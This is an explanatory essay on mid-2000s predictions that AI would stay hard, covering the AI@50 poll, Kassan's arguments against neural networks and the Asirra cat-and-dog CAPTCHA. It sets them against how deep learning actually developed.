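# Mid-2000s claims that AI would stay hard: which failed, which held, and why

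## What could AI do in the mid-2000s, and who said the rest would stay hard?

Between about 2003 and 2010, some philosophers, economists, neuroscientists and computer scientists argued in print that machines would not soon, or would never, see, learn, remember, understand or act as people do. People had argued this since artificial intelligence (AI) research began in the 1950s, but these authors wrote just before a method called deep learning became dominant in about 2012. Machines then did some of the things they had thought out of reach, though other tasks, especially ones that need hands, have proved much harder to automate. Most of the authors also gave reasons, which can be judged separately from their forecasts. Someone could reason badly and still be right about the outcome, or notice something true about the machines of 2006 and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

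### The field around 2006

AI's most famous success by the mid-2000s was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Newer successes included robot vacuum cleaners, which were on sale in shops. In October 2005 a driverless car from Stanford University won a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert and a $2 million prize from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Peter Norvig of Google could point to programs that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

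Each of these machines did one thing. *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006), an anniversary article for the London newspaper The Independent, gave everyday examples: dictation software turned speech into text but could not discuss it, and a digital camera could steady a picture but could not tell what was in it. That September, the British programmer Rollo Carpenter won £1,000 for Joan, the most humanlike entry in the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs. No one won the £50,000 offered for a program that judges could not tell from a person.

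In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report *The Singularity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed abilities that AI still lacked. A machine with general intelligence, he wrote, would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years, or a hundred. In the same issue, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed showing a machine a picture and asking it for a short description of what was happening. They wrote that no program came close to doing this, and called image understanding "one of the great unsolved problems" of the field.

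It puzzled outsiders that a computer could beat Kasparov at chess but not recognise a cat. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, told the student newspaper that researchers "did some of the hard stuff early" while some of the easy stuff was almost impossible (The Dartmouth, *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, 2006). For example, he said, a machine can store the word for a staircase but has none of the background knowledge that makes a person think of going up or down. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers are often good at tasks people find hard, but they struggle with perception and movement, which people find easy.

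They disagreed about how to close the gap. In symbolic AI, the older approach, people write down facts and rules, and a program reasons from them. Given that all birds lay eggs and that penguins are birds, it can work out that penguins lay eggs. By 2006 many researchers preferred statistical methods, which drop most of the rules and estimate what is probable from large collections of examples. The Stanford car used these methods to drive. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told Bradbury that a robot cannot tell exactly where the road is, so "it has to guess".

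A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, which are adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a procedure automatically adjusts the parameters, using examples or feedback, so that the network makes fewer errors. For example, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits starts by guessing more or less at random, and the procedure changes the parameters slightly after each wrong guess. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers of units on large amounts of data. The large language models of the 2020s are very large neural networks of this kind, which developers first train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In 2006 only a small minority of AI researchers were interested in neural networks,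 as the conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary shows.

### AI@50 and its poll

The field got its name from a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. On 13–15 July 2006 the college held an anniversary conference, AI@50, where all five surviving participants of the original project spoke. No title in the programme contains the word "neural", and only one ninety-minute session was on neural networks (Dartmouth College, 2006). It had two talks, one by Geoffrey Hinton and Simon Osindero of Toronto and the other by Richard Granger of Dartmouth.

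The more heated dispute was between logic and statistics. John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 project and coined the term "artificial intelligence", still favoured logic. Ronald Brachman defended the old idea that a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. David Mumford, a mathematician, answered that probability had been displacing "brittle" logic for fifty years. Eugene Charniak, who worked on language, said, "Statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works." Pat Langley wanted a return to human psychology. The statisticians were closer to what followed, since deep learning also depends on data, but most of them were using other methods.

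The five veterans differed just as widely about the future. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely, but not assured, by 2056. Oliver Selfridge expected machines to plan more and have something like feelings, but to remain below human level. Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination. Marvin Minsky said progress depended on a few bright people following their own ideas, and complained that too many such people were going into business or law. Only Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off, and he saw the danger as political. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had not been at the 1956 meeting, made bolder predictions than any of them, and many in the room disagreed with him.

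The organisers also polled the audience, who used wireless voting devices to answer 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. The organisers did not publish the results, but passed them on to Müller and Bostrom, who printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, six (5%) chose "within 10 years", three (2%) chose 11 to 25 years, 14 (11%) chose 26 to 50 years, 50 (41%) chose more than 50 years and 50 (41%) chose never.

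The two 41% figures come from an informal poll of a mixed crowd, though later writers have quoted them as expert opinion. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) reports a warning from Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that many of the voters were probably students. The evidence partly supports him. The programme names some forty speakers, so even if every speaker voted, about two thirds of the votes came from other people, and DARPA had paid for a contingent of graduate students and young postdoctoral researchers to attend.

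Muehlhauser also worried about the wording. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" echoes the proposal for the 1956 project, and a voter could easily take it to include consciousness. According to Bradbury, McCarthy himself used "human-level AI" to mean a machine that really has a mind. Two more questions from the same day strengthen the suspicion. When the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought, 21% said never. When they asked the same about the brain's architecture, 14% said never. Fewer people answered these questions (89 and 110), and understanding how to build something is not the same as building it, but the drop from 41% is large. The drop is larger still in a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as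 a typical human", and only seven of 170 respondents said that the chance of one would never reach 50%. These were different people some years later, so wording may not explain the whole difference. The AI@50 poll is fair evidence that an audience close to the field expected no quick success, but it does not reliably show that two in five experts thought success impossible.

The six people who said "within 10 years" had been proved wrong by 2016. The fifty who said "more than 50 years" can't be proved right before 2056, though they could be proved wrong sooner.

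### The sceptics

People who put their predictions in writing gave reasons, which a show of hands does not record, and some were far more specific about what machines would fail to do.

Peter Kassan, a computer scientist, gave the harshest verdict in *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in the magazine Skeptic in 2006. He reviewed neural networks, symbolic AI and robotics, found "nothing but promises and failures" after fifty years, and called the goal of human-level intelligence a mirage. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been criticising the field since 1965, when he compared it to alchemy in a paper for the RAND Corporation. In 2007 he argued that a machine would need something like a human body and human concerns to grasp what matters in a situation.

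In a 2004 book, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which jobs computers would take over. They listed driving in traffic among the tasks that would be hard to automate, because nobody could write down the rules for it.

Chris Chatham, who wrote a blog on cognitive neuroscience, thought that appreciating the differences between brains and computers might be crucial to creating AI (*10 Important Differences Between Brains and Computers*, 2007). He was not hostile to AI, and neither were the Microsoft researchers who built a security product that relied on the weakness of computer vision the same year. The product, Asirra, was a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked users to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. In *Asirra*, Elson, Douceur and colleagues expected computers to have almost no chance of passing, "barring a major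 advance in machine vision".

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had worked on AI as a student, answered Kurzweil in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008). He wrote that if forced at gunpoint to guess, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he added in brackets that there was obvious potential for "black swans", large events that nobody sees coming. In *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) declared speech recognition dead, arguing that its accuracy had stopped improving in 2001. Fortner wrote slightly later than the others, but his measurements run no later than 2006, so he was judging the same technology.

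The sceptics named here made claims that are specific enough to check and still well known. A confident forecast that failed is probably remembered longer than a cautious one that came true. Because the sample isn't random, their record can show how particular arguments failed or held up, but not how often sceptics in general were wrong.

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled a broader collection of AI forecasts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They searched the online literature and found 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for AI's arrival. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, report that over a third of the dated predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread)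 of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. An author's credentials are evidently not much of a guide in this field, which is a good reason to look at the arguments instead.

### How to score a forecast

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types. The first type gives a date or an outcome. Scenarios describe what will follow if certain conditions hold, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI becomes cheap to copy. Plans are claims that a particular method will work if someone carries it out. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers everything else, including problems with an approach and claims that AI is impossible. Most of the sceptics' arguments belong to this last type, which is too broad for judging which of them held up. It helps to split them by what evidence would count against them.

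A claim that machines will never do something is the most vulnerable kind, because one working machine would refute it. No number of failures can confirm it, since the next attempt may succeed. But the claim becomes more plausible if many capable, well-funded people spend twenty years trying to build such a machine and fail.

A claim that something will not happen soon is easier to settle, provided the author said how soon. Aaronson roughly did. Human-level AI at any time this century would prove his guess wrong, though he allowed for black swans and so would not be very surprised. Where an author gave no date, it is fairest to read the claim as a reader of the time would have.

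A conditional claim is a prediction that a task will stay hard unless a named advance occurs. It is wrong if a machine can do the task without that advance. If the advance comes first and a machine can then do the task, the author was right about the obstacle, though readers who overlooked the condition may have been badly misled. A vague condition can make the claim impossible to disprove. For example, once a computer can tell cats from dogs, almost anyone will agree that a major advance in machine vision must have occurred. Such a claim is useful only if other tasks provide independent evidence of the advance.

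Predicting when conditions of this kind will be met is also very hard. Armstrong and colleagues distinguished "grind", where steady work and resources are enough, from "insight", where someone needs a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take. As an example of insight, Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that was unsolved when they wrote, and asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved.

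For each claim, we need to know whether the capability arrived, when it did, and whether the stated reason was sound. The last question takes the most care. Armstrong and colleagues list six kinds of support for a prediction: models of cause and effect, extrapolation of a trend, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. They also warn that hindsight makes whatever happened look obvious. Their case studies show that the apparent strength of a prediction's support can be a poor guide to whether it comes true. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth project came from some of the most qualified people alive and broke the problem into sensible parts, but it was badly wrong about how quickly the problem would be solved. Dreyfus had no technical background in AI, yet much of his 1965 criticism was correct.

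Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds, who drew on a mathematical result to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This claim limits AI less than it might seem to, because it still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

Other claims are too broad to score, such as those IEEE Spectrum collected in 2008 when it asked ten scientists and technologists about the "singularity". This is roughly the idea that machines cleverer than people will design still cleverer ones, at an increasing pace, until the future becomes impossible to foresee. According to a blog post from that year, *The Singularity* (2008), only three of the ten expected it within 70 years. Douglas Hofstadter, who studied computer models of thought, doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, a co-founder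 of Intel, was also sceptical and said he did not know why, though he mentioned human fingers. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and compared it with the jet-packs and domed cities predicted in his childhood, which had never arrived.

The magazine's labels don't help in scoring such answers. The philosopher Bostrom complained that a chart in the same issue labeled him a "true believer" who expected the event within 30 years, next to a correct quotation in which he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. Scoring has to start from what each person wrote, and Pinker's answer is unclear about what he was ruling out. The introduction to the issue, IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, is largely about people who hope to escape death by loading their minds into computers. Pinker could be right that this will not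 happen even if machines learn to do every job. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, took nearly that position in the same set of answers. He said that a singularity in the sense of runaway growth would never happen, but that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, and "this might happen quickly".

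## Could neural networks be made large enough to learn hard tasks?

In his 2006 article for Skeptic, Kassan argued that neural networks were far too small to do what a brain does, and that nobody could write or test one large enough. He gave numbers for each step, and most of his arithmetic is right. His main mistake was to assume that people would have to write a large network by hand, as they write a word processor.

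### Connections, lines of code and errors

Kassan wrote that a typical network of the time had no more than 64 input units, about as many "hidden" units in the middle, and between one and 256 outputs. He then imagined a generous version with three layers of 64 units. Every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, and the output units were also connected to each other so that only one could stay active. He said this network could have at most about 17 million connections.

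That is 64 × 64 × 64 × 64, but he should have added the layers' connections together. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between the first and second layers, another 4,096 between the second and third, and 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 between pairs of output units. The total is 10,208, so his figure was about 1,600 times too high.

The slip weakened his own case. He put the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) in the human cortex at 1,000 trillion, and thought each would take at least 10,000 numbers to describe. He divided the product by his mistaken total of 17 million and concluded that the cortex was at least 600 billion times as complicated as any artificial network. With the correct total, he could have said 980 trillion times.

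He then calculated that if every synapse needed only one line of code, a program to simulate the cortex would be 25 million times the size of Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million lines. Big software projects fail more often than small ones, so he put the chance of finishing this one at effectively zero. He also estimated that the program would contain about 20 trillion errors, based on the lowest error rate anyone had observed in software, which was 2.5 errors per "function point" (a unit engineers use to measure how much a program does). His size comparison is correct. He doesn't show the working for the error estimate, but it is consistent with about 125 lines per function point, which is reasonable.

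He also did not think faster computers would help. He wrote that even with unlimited computing power and storage, "we wouldn't know what to do with it", because the programs did not exist.

Networks have since grown to trillions of parameters. Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date (one whose parameters anyone can download). Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, though according to NVIDIA it uses only 95 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The French company Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

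Kimi K3 has about 165,000 times as many parameters as Kassan's mistaken maximum, and about 270 million times as many as the correct one. If each parameter counted as a line of code, the model would be as long as 70,000 copies of Windows and, at his error rate, would contain 56 billion errors. Yet Xinhua reported that when it came out in July 2026, it ranked third in overall intelligence on one independent company's tests. It has only one parameter for about every 350 synapses in Kassan's estimate. He had assumed that a machine would have to model the brain synapse by synapse, but networks became very capable long before they had that many parameters.

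### What the lines-of-code argument missed

Kassan came close to the answer when he allowed that "the program itself might be relatively simple" if the numbers describing the brain's cells and connections held all the complexity. But he called the distinction between program and data unimportant. It is crucial, because training can find the data, so people only have to write the program.

The program for a neural network sets up the units and connections, gives each parameter a starting value, usually random, and then repeats one adjustment procedure many times. The program hardly gets longer as the network grows. An instruction to connect one layer of 64 units to another creates 4,096 parameters. If the programmer changes both 64s to 4,096, the same instruction creates 16,777,216, which happens to be 64 × 64 × 64 × 64, the number Kassan reached by mistake. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition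 network that made deep learning famous, has two neighbouring layers of 4,096 units each.

The adjustment procedure is gradient descent. Suppose a very small network has one unit with two inputs, which measure the ink in two parts of a picture. It should output 1 if the picture shows a handwritten seven, and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each input by a parameter, called a weight, and adds the results. The weights start at 0.2 and 0.4, and the first training picture, a seven, gives inputs of 1 and 0.5. One step of training goes like this:

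1. Calculate the output: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4.
2. Measure the error. The right answer is 1, so the output is 0.6 too low. Squaring this gives an error of 0.36.
3. Work out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. This slope is −2 × 0.6 × the input, which comes to −1.2 for the first weight and −0.6 for the second. The minus signs mean that raising either weight would reduce the error.
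4. Move each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, here by a tenth of its slope. The first weight goes from 0.2 to 0.32 and the second from 0.4 to 0.46.

For the same picture, the output is now 0.32 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the squared error has fallen from 0.36 to about 0.20. The second weight moved half as far as the first because its input was half as large.

Mathematicians call the full set of slopes the gradient. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the same rule for a network of any size, which is to adjust the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. A change that improves the output for one picture can worsen it for another, so training usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples and takes many small steps. In a network with several layers, a method called backpropagation calculates the slopes for the last layer first, then uses each layer's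 slopes to calculate those of the layer before it. A single pass back through the layers gives the slope for every weight, however many there are.

AlexNet had 60 million parameters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes training it on 128 images at a time, with about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. That makes roughly 840,000 steps, and these steps, rather than a person, set the final value of every parameter.

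This also undermines the estimate of 20 trillion errors, which is based on people writing code line by line. One wrong line can stop an ordinary program, but a network can often lose many units and still give a good answer. AlexNet's designers switched off about half the units in two layers during training, chosen at random each time, so that the rest would learn not to depend on them.

### Testing without trying every input

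Kassan wrote that engineers test software by confirming that it does what its specification requires for every possible input. He argued that this was hopeless with a neural network, since even an 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares has 2^64 possible patterns, or about 18 quintillion. He was right about this number, and checking all the patterns at a billion a second would take 585 years.

But nobody tests ordinary software this way either. There are more ways to type fourteen letters into a word processor than there are patterns on that grid. Engineers test a selection of inputs, and neural network developers do the same more systematically. They keep some labelled examples out of training and count how many the finished network gets wrong. If these examples are a random sample of the cases the network will be used on, its error rate on them is a good estimate of its overall error rate.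 Opinion polls work on the same principle, and a poll of a large country doesn't need many more people than a poll of a small one.

The likely size of the mistake in such an estimate follows from a theorem that Wilson (2025) sets out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. In the simplest case, where the test examples played no part in training, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

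true error rate ≤ error rate on the test + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of test examples, and δ is the chance of being wrong that the tester accepts. The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs. AlexNet took in 150,528 numbers per picture, so the number of possible pictures was greater than a 1 followed by 362,000 zeros. One of its tests used about 150,000 images, so with δ at 1%, the last term is 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. AlexNet got 17.0% of that test wrong, so its true error rate on such pictures was very probably below 17.4%.

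The formula also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose between versions of the network, which may not hold here. Krizhevsky and colleagues had the answers to that test, which came from a 2010 contest, and did most of their experiments on it. They did not have the answers to the test images for the 2012 contest, which made AlexNet famous.

Even a perfectly run test measures only average accuracy on pictures like those in the test. It does not guarantee the right answer for any particular picture, and it reveals little about kinds of picture that are rare or absent in the test. This hardly matters for software that sorts holiday photographs, but part of Kassan's worry remains for uses where a single mistake could kill someone.

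### Why researchers did not expect deep learning

In the mid-2000s most machine-learning researchers expected little of neural networks. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes an introductory AI course at Princeton in autumn 2008 that gave a student the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Hinton told VentureBeat that as recently as 2007 people thought it inappropriate to have two papers on deep learning at one conference. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the leading conference on computer vision rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

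Researchers had some evidence for their doubts. LeCun had used neural networks to read handwriting in the 1990s, and at one point his system read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. But attempts to extend the method to larger, more complicated images went badly. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) says that experiments had shown by the late 1980s that networks with many layers were hard to train by backpropagation. The gradients tend to shrink towards zero or grow out of control as the calculation passes back through the layers.

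Another fear was that training would get stuck. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. It can reach a point where no small step reduces the error further, even though other parameters would work much better. Researchers call such a point a local minimum.

They also worried that a large network would memorise its training examples. A network with more adjustable parameters than examples may be able to store the right answer to each one and learn nothing that applies to new cases, a failure called overfitting. *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, a 1998 physics paper, raised this concern about a simple kind of learning machine with far more parameters than training data.

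That paper was about a rival method, the support vector machine, which seemed to avoid both problems. It looks for the boundary that separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. Its training problem has no false valleys, so training always reaches the lowest point, and mathematicians had a better theory of how well it would do on new examples. By 2008 many researchers had switched to it, which was sensible at the time because it worked best on the computers and data they had.

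The essayist gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that these comparisons were misleading. When data and computing power are scarce, researchers can get better results by building expert knowledge into a program. A general method that has to learn everything from examples does worst under those conditions, even if it would win with a thousand times more data and computing power. It therefore looks useless and attracts little research, so nobody finds the techniques that would make it work. On this account, better ideas alone would not have helped much in the 1970s or 1980s. Gwern could not name a graph of past performance that should have changed people's minds.

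This explanation was given in hindsight, so it is hard to test, but the people who built AlexNet gave much the same one. Looking back, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. Hinton and LeCun told VentureBeat that they had been convinced all along. They deserve credit for persisting, but even Hinton thought good machine translation by neural networks would take many years longer than it did.

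### ImageNet, graphics processors and AlexNet

The data came from Fei-Fei Li, who started as a professor at Princeton in January 2007. She had already built a collection of 9,000 labelled pictures in 101 categories, and now wanted one that covered nearly every kind of object people commonly meet. "I think you've taken this idea way too far," a mentor told her. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that choosing and labelling the pictures with a team of undergraduates would take more than 18 years. They instead hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which cut the time to two years. The result, ImageNet, had 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Understanding AI recounts that the organisers of a 2009 conference let Li present it only as a poster.

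The computing power came from graphics processors, chips made to draw scenes in video games. They do many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network consists largely of such calculations. In late 2006, the year of Kassan's article, the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics processors for other work, but investors were unimpressed. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech. After telling a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, Hinton asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

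To attract interest in ImageNet, Li started an annual contest using 1,000 of the categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but the second winner was only slightly better than the first. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered neural networks they had trained on graphics processors. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The entry averaged the answers of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would also have won easily.

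AlexNet's design was fairly close to that of the networks LeCun had built in the 1990s. A network he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many parameters. Training it took five to six days on two graphics processors. According to Understanding AI, these were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have needed years.

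Better technique helped too. The designers used a simpler formula for each unit's output, which in one test let a smaller network reach a given error rate six times as fast. But the main lesson was about scale. In 2006 Kassan had written that nobody would know what to do with unlimited computing power. Six years later Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets to become available". By 2015 faster hardware, more layers and other technical advances had cut the error rate by another factor of three.

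### Why large networks do not only memorise

AlexNet showed that a large network could learn, but it did not explain why the two fears about training had been exaggerated. One fear was that training would get stuck in a bad local minimum. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) measured the error of several modern networks along a straight line from their random starting parameters to their trained ones, and found no significant obstacle. Bad local minima do exist, and *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) constructed datasets that produce them, but they seldom cause trouble in practice. Making a network larger also seems to help. *Application of Deep Learning for Predictive Maintenance of Oilfield Equipment* (2023) summarises earlier experiments in which small networks were more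 likely to end up in a bad minimum, while most of the minima found by large networks were about equally good.

AlexNet was in danger of memorising its training set. It had 60 million parameters, but its 1.2 million labels supplied only about 12 million bits of information, since choosing one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits (ten yes-or-no answers). Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the network overfitted substantially without countermeasures. They multiplied the training set by 2,048 using shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. Switching off units at random during training also reduced overfitting.

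When researchers tried still larger networks, the results surprised them. Classical theory predicted that as a model grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, because it starts to memorise. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes a different pattern, called double descent. The error does rise until the network is about large enough to fit every training example, but beyond that size it can fall again, and extremely large networks often do better than small ones. Double descent also appears in other kinds of model, including decision trees.

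Wilson explains this with an example from school algebra. Suppose some points lie on a straight line, and a program can fit them with any curve containing powers of x up to x^15. Many wild curves pass through all the points. But if higher powers are penalized, the program will fit the straight line, and will use a more complicated curve only when the data require one. In Wilson's experiments on three problems, the flexible curve with the penalty did as well as or better than both a simple curve and a flexible one without the penalty, whether there were few examples or many. He argues that large networks similarly tend toward simple solutions, even without an explicit penalty. The theorem depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, and a network with billions of parameters may compress well.

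Explanations of double descent differ. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) treats it as a phase transition in training, like the sudden changes physicists study in matter. Wilson thinks decades-old mathematics explains most of it, though he does not claim that anyone fully understands deep learning. The doubters of 2008 were right that a large network can memorise, since networks can learn even randomly altered labels perfectly, but they were wrong to think this would stop it from learning anything else.

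### No specification, and hard to trace

Some of what Kassan wrote about testing is still true. He complained that neural networks come with no detailed specification, only a vague instruction to learn a pattern. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show an elephant, which is one reason to use a network for the task. Labelled examples replace the specification, but only for the cases they cover.

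He also wrote that nobody could fix a network that misbehaved, because its behaviour came from an "untraceable and unpredictable network of interconnections". Fixing has proved the easier part, since developers can train a network further without knowing which connections were at fault. For example, Stanciuc reported that Mistral gave Large 4 three weeks of extra training before releasing its parameters, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. But extra training can change behaviour that was fine before, so developers have to retest the network.

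Tracing is harder but possible. Krizhevsky and colleagues could already see that units in AlexNet's first layer responded to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic followed some of the steps inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. They had traced a cause to its effect inside a very large network, which Kassan thought nobody could do. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for short, simple prompts it captured only part of what the model was doing.

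## Did computers learn to tell a cat from a dog?

Kassan dismissed neural networks altogether. The Microsoft researchers who built Asirra, the cat-and-dog test for websites, made a much narrower forecast. They believed programs would struggle to sort more than 60% of the photographs correctly, when random guessing would get 50%. Less than five months after they presented the test at a conference, Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center had a program that got 82.7% right without using deep learning.

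### Why Microsoft chose pets

In 2007 most websites kept out automated programs by asking visitors to retype distorted letters. Programs were getting better at reading the letters, so websites distorted them further, until people had trouble too. According to The New York Times' *A Dog or a Cat?* (2007), the technology chief of an online recruitment firm estimated that he failed Ticketmaster's puzzle about one time in four.

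In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues had proposed basing such tests on unsolved problems in AI, so that anyone who wrote a program that passed would have made progress on the problem. Whoever designs such a test is therefore betting that its problem will stay unsolved for a while, which makes Asirra a more serious forecast than an opinion in a magazine.

Asirra showed 12 photographs at a time from Petfinder, a site that finds homes for pets. Animal shelter volunteers had already labelled Petfinder's three million pictures. Jeremy Elson of the Asirra team told The Spokesman-Review that people could tell dogs from cats "far better than computers". His colleague John Douceur told the New York paper that the task was "wildly hard" for software.

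People passed 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds, but this figure depends on a lenient rule. Under the rule, described in Microsoft's patent *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit*, a visitor who got 11 of the 12 photographs right received partial credit, and passed by getting at least 11 right on the next set. This reduced the share of people who failed after two sets from 2.8% to 0.4%. If the two attempts were independent, the 2.8% figure implies that about 17% of people failed a single set, which corresponds to about 98.5% accuracy per photograph. The patent mentions that young cats and dogs can be harder to classify.

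### Where "1 in 54,000" came from

A program that guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of classifying each photograph correctly, so its chance of getting all 12 right is 1 in 2^12, or 1 in 4,096. Elson and colleagues consulted experts in computer vision and concluded that accuracy above 60% "will be difficult without a significant advance". The organisers of a later contest, whose text Hugging Face reproduces, called this consultation an informal poll. At 60% accuracy per photograph, the chance of getting all 12 right is 0.6^12, or about 1 in 459.

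That would not stop a determined spammer. Aleksey Kolupaev, a programmer in Kiev who sold software for beating these tests, told The New York Times that a program which succeeded once in a hundred tries was good enough, because "you just hit the site 100 times". The Asirra team therefore wanted a way to penalize repeated failure. Their published figure of 1 in 54,000 is the chance that a program with 60% accuracy would pass under two scoring rules combined.

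One is the partial-credit rule. If *a* is the chance of getting all 12 right and *b* the chance of getting exactly 11 right, the average number of sets a program needs for each pass is

(1 + b) / (a + b(a + b))

For a 60% program, *a* is 0.0022 and *b* is 0.0174, which gives 404. The rule allowed most of the people who had failed to pass, but it raises the pass rate of a program this weak only from 1 in 459 to 1 in 404.

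The other rule appears in *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets*, a patent application by Elson, Howell and Douceur (2009). Each internet address starts with an allowance of, for example, 100 attempts. Every answer uses one, and a correct answer restores a few. Once the allowance runs out, a visitor must pass twice within a small number of tries. If that number is three, the chance of passing is roughly 3 × (1/404)², or 1 in 54,400. Three is an inference, since the application's example uses five tries, but it reproduces the published figure almost exactly.

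The figure applied only to an address that had used up its allowance, and a spammer who controlled many computers would have a fresh allowance on each. With a 1 in 404 chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 22% chance of at least one pass. The original figure also depended heavily on the experts' 60%. The calculation raises that number to the twelfth power and then roughly squares the result, so even a modest error in it would make the final answer very inaccurate.

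### Golle's program

*Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) described a program that measured the colours and textures in each picture and classified it using support vector machines, the rival to neural networks. The program learned from 8,000 labelled photographs and classified 82.7% of 2,000 others correctly. At that rate, the chance of getting all 12 photographs in an ASIRRA challenge right is 0.827^12, or about 1 in 10. The experts' estimate implied a chance of 0.2%, about one fiftieth as high.

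The partial-credit rule now helped attackers. At 82.7% accuracy, the formula above gives a program one pass about every six and a half sets, compared with nearly ten without the rule. Golle recommended dropping the rule. The limit on repeated attempts still gave useful protection, and he thought Asirra could remain in service with suitable settings.

The experts had underestimated what the methods of their own day could do. Their forecast said only that more than 60% would be difficult "without a significant advance", so it would still hold if Golle's program was such an advance. But the program used support vector machines and measurements of colour and texture, all of which were well established. A real advance in machine vision should also have shown up in other tasks, and there is little sign of one. In a 2011 contest that required programs to find whole animals in photographs, a leading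 method scored an average precision of only 31.7% on cats and 22.1% on dogs, against 54% on bicycles. Average precision falls when a program misses animals or raises false alarms.

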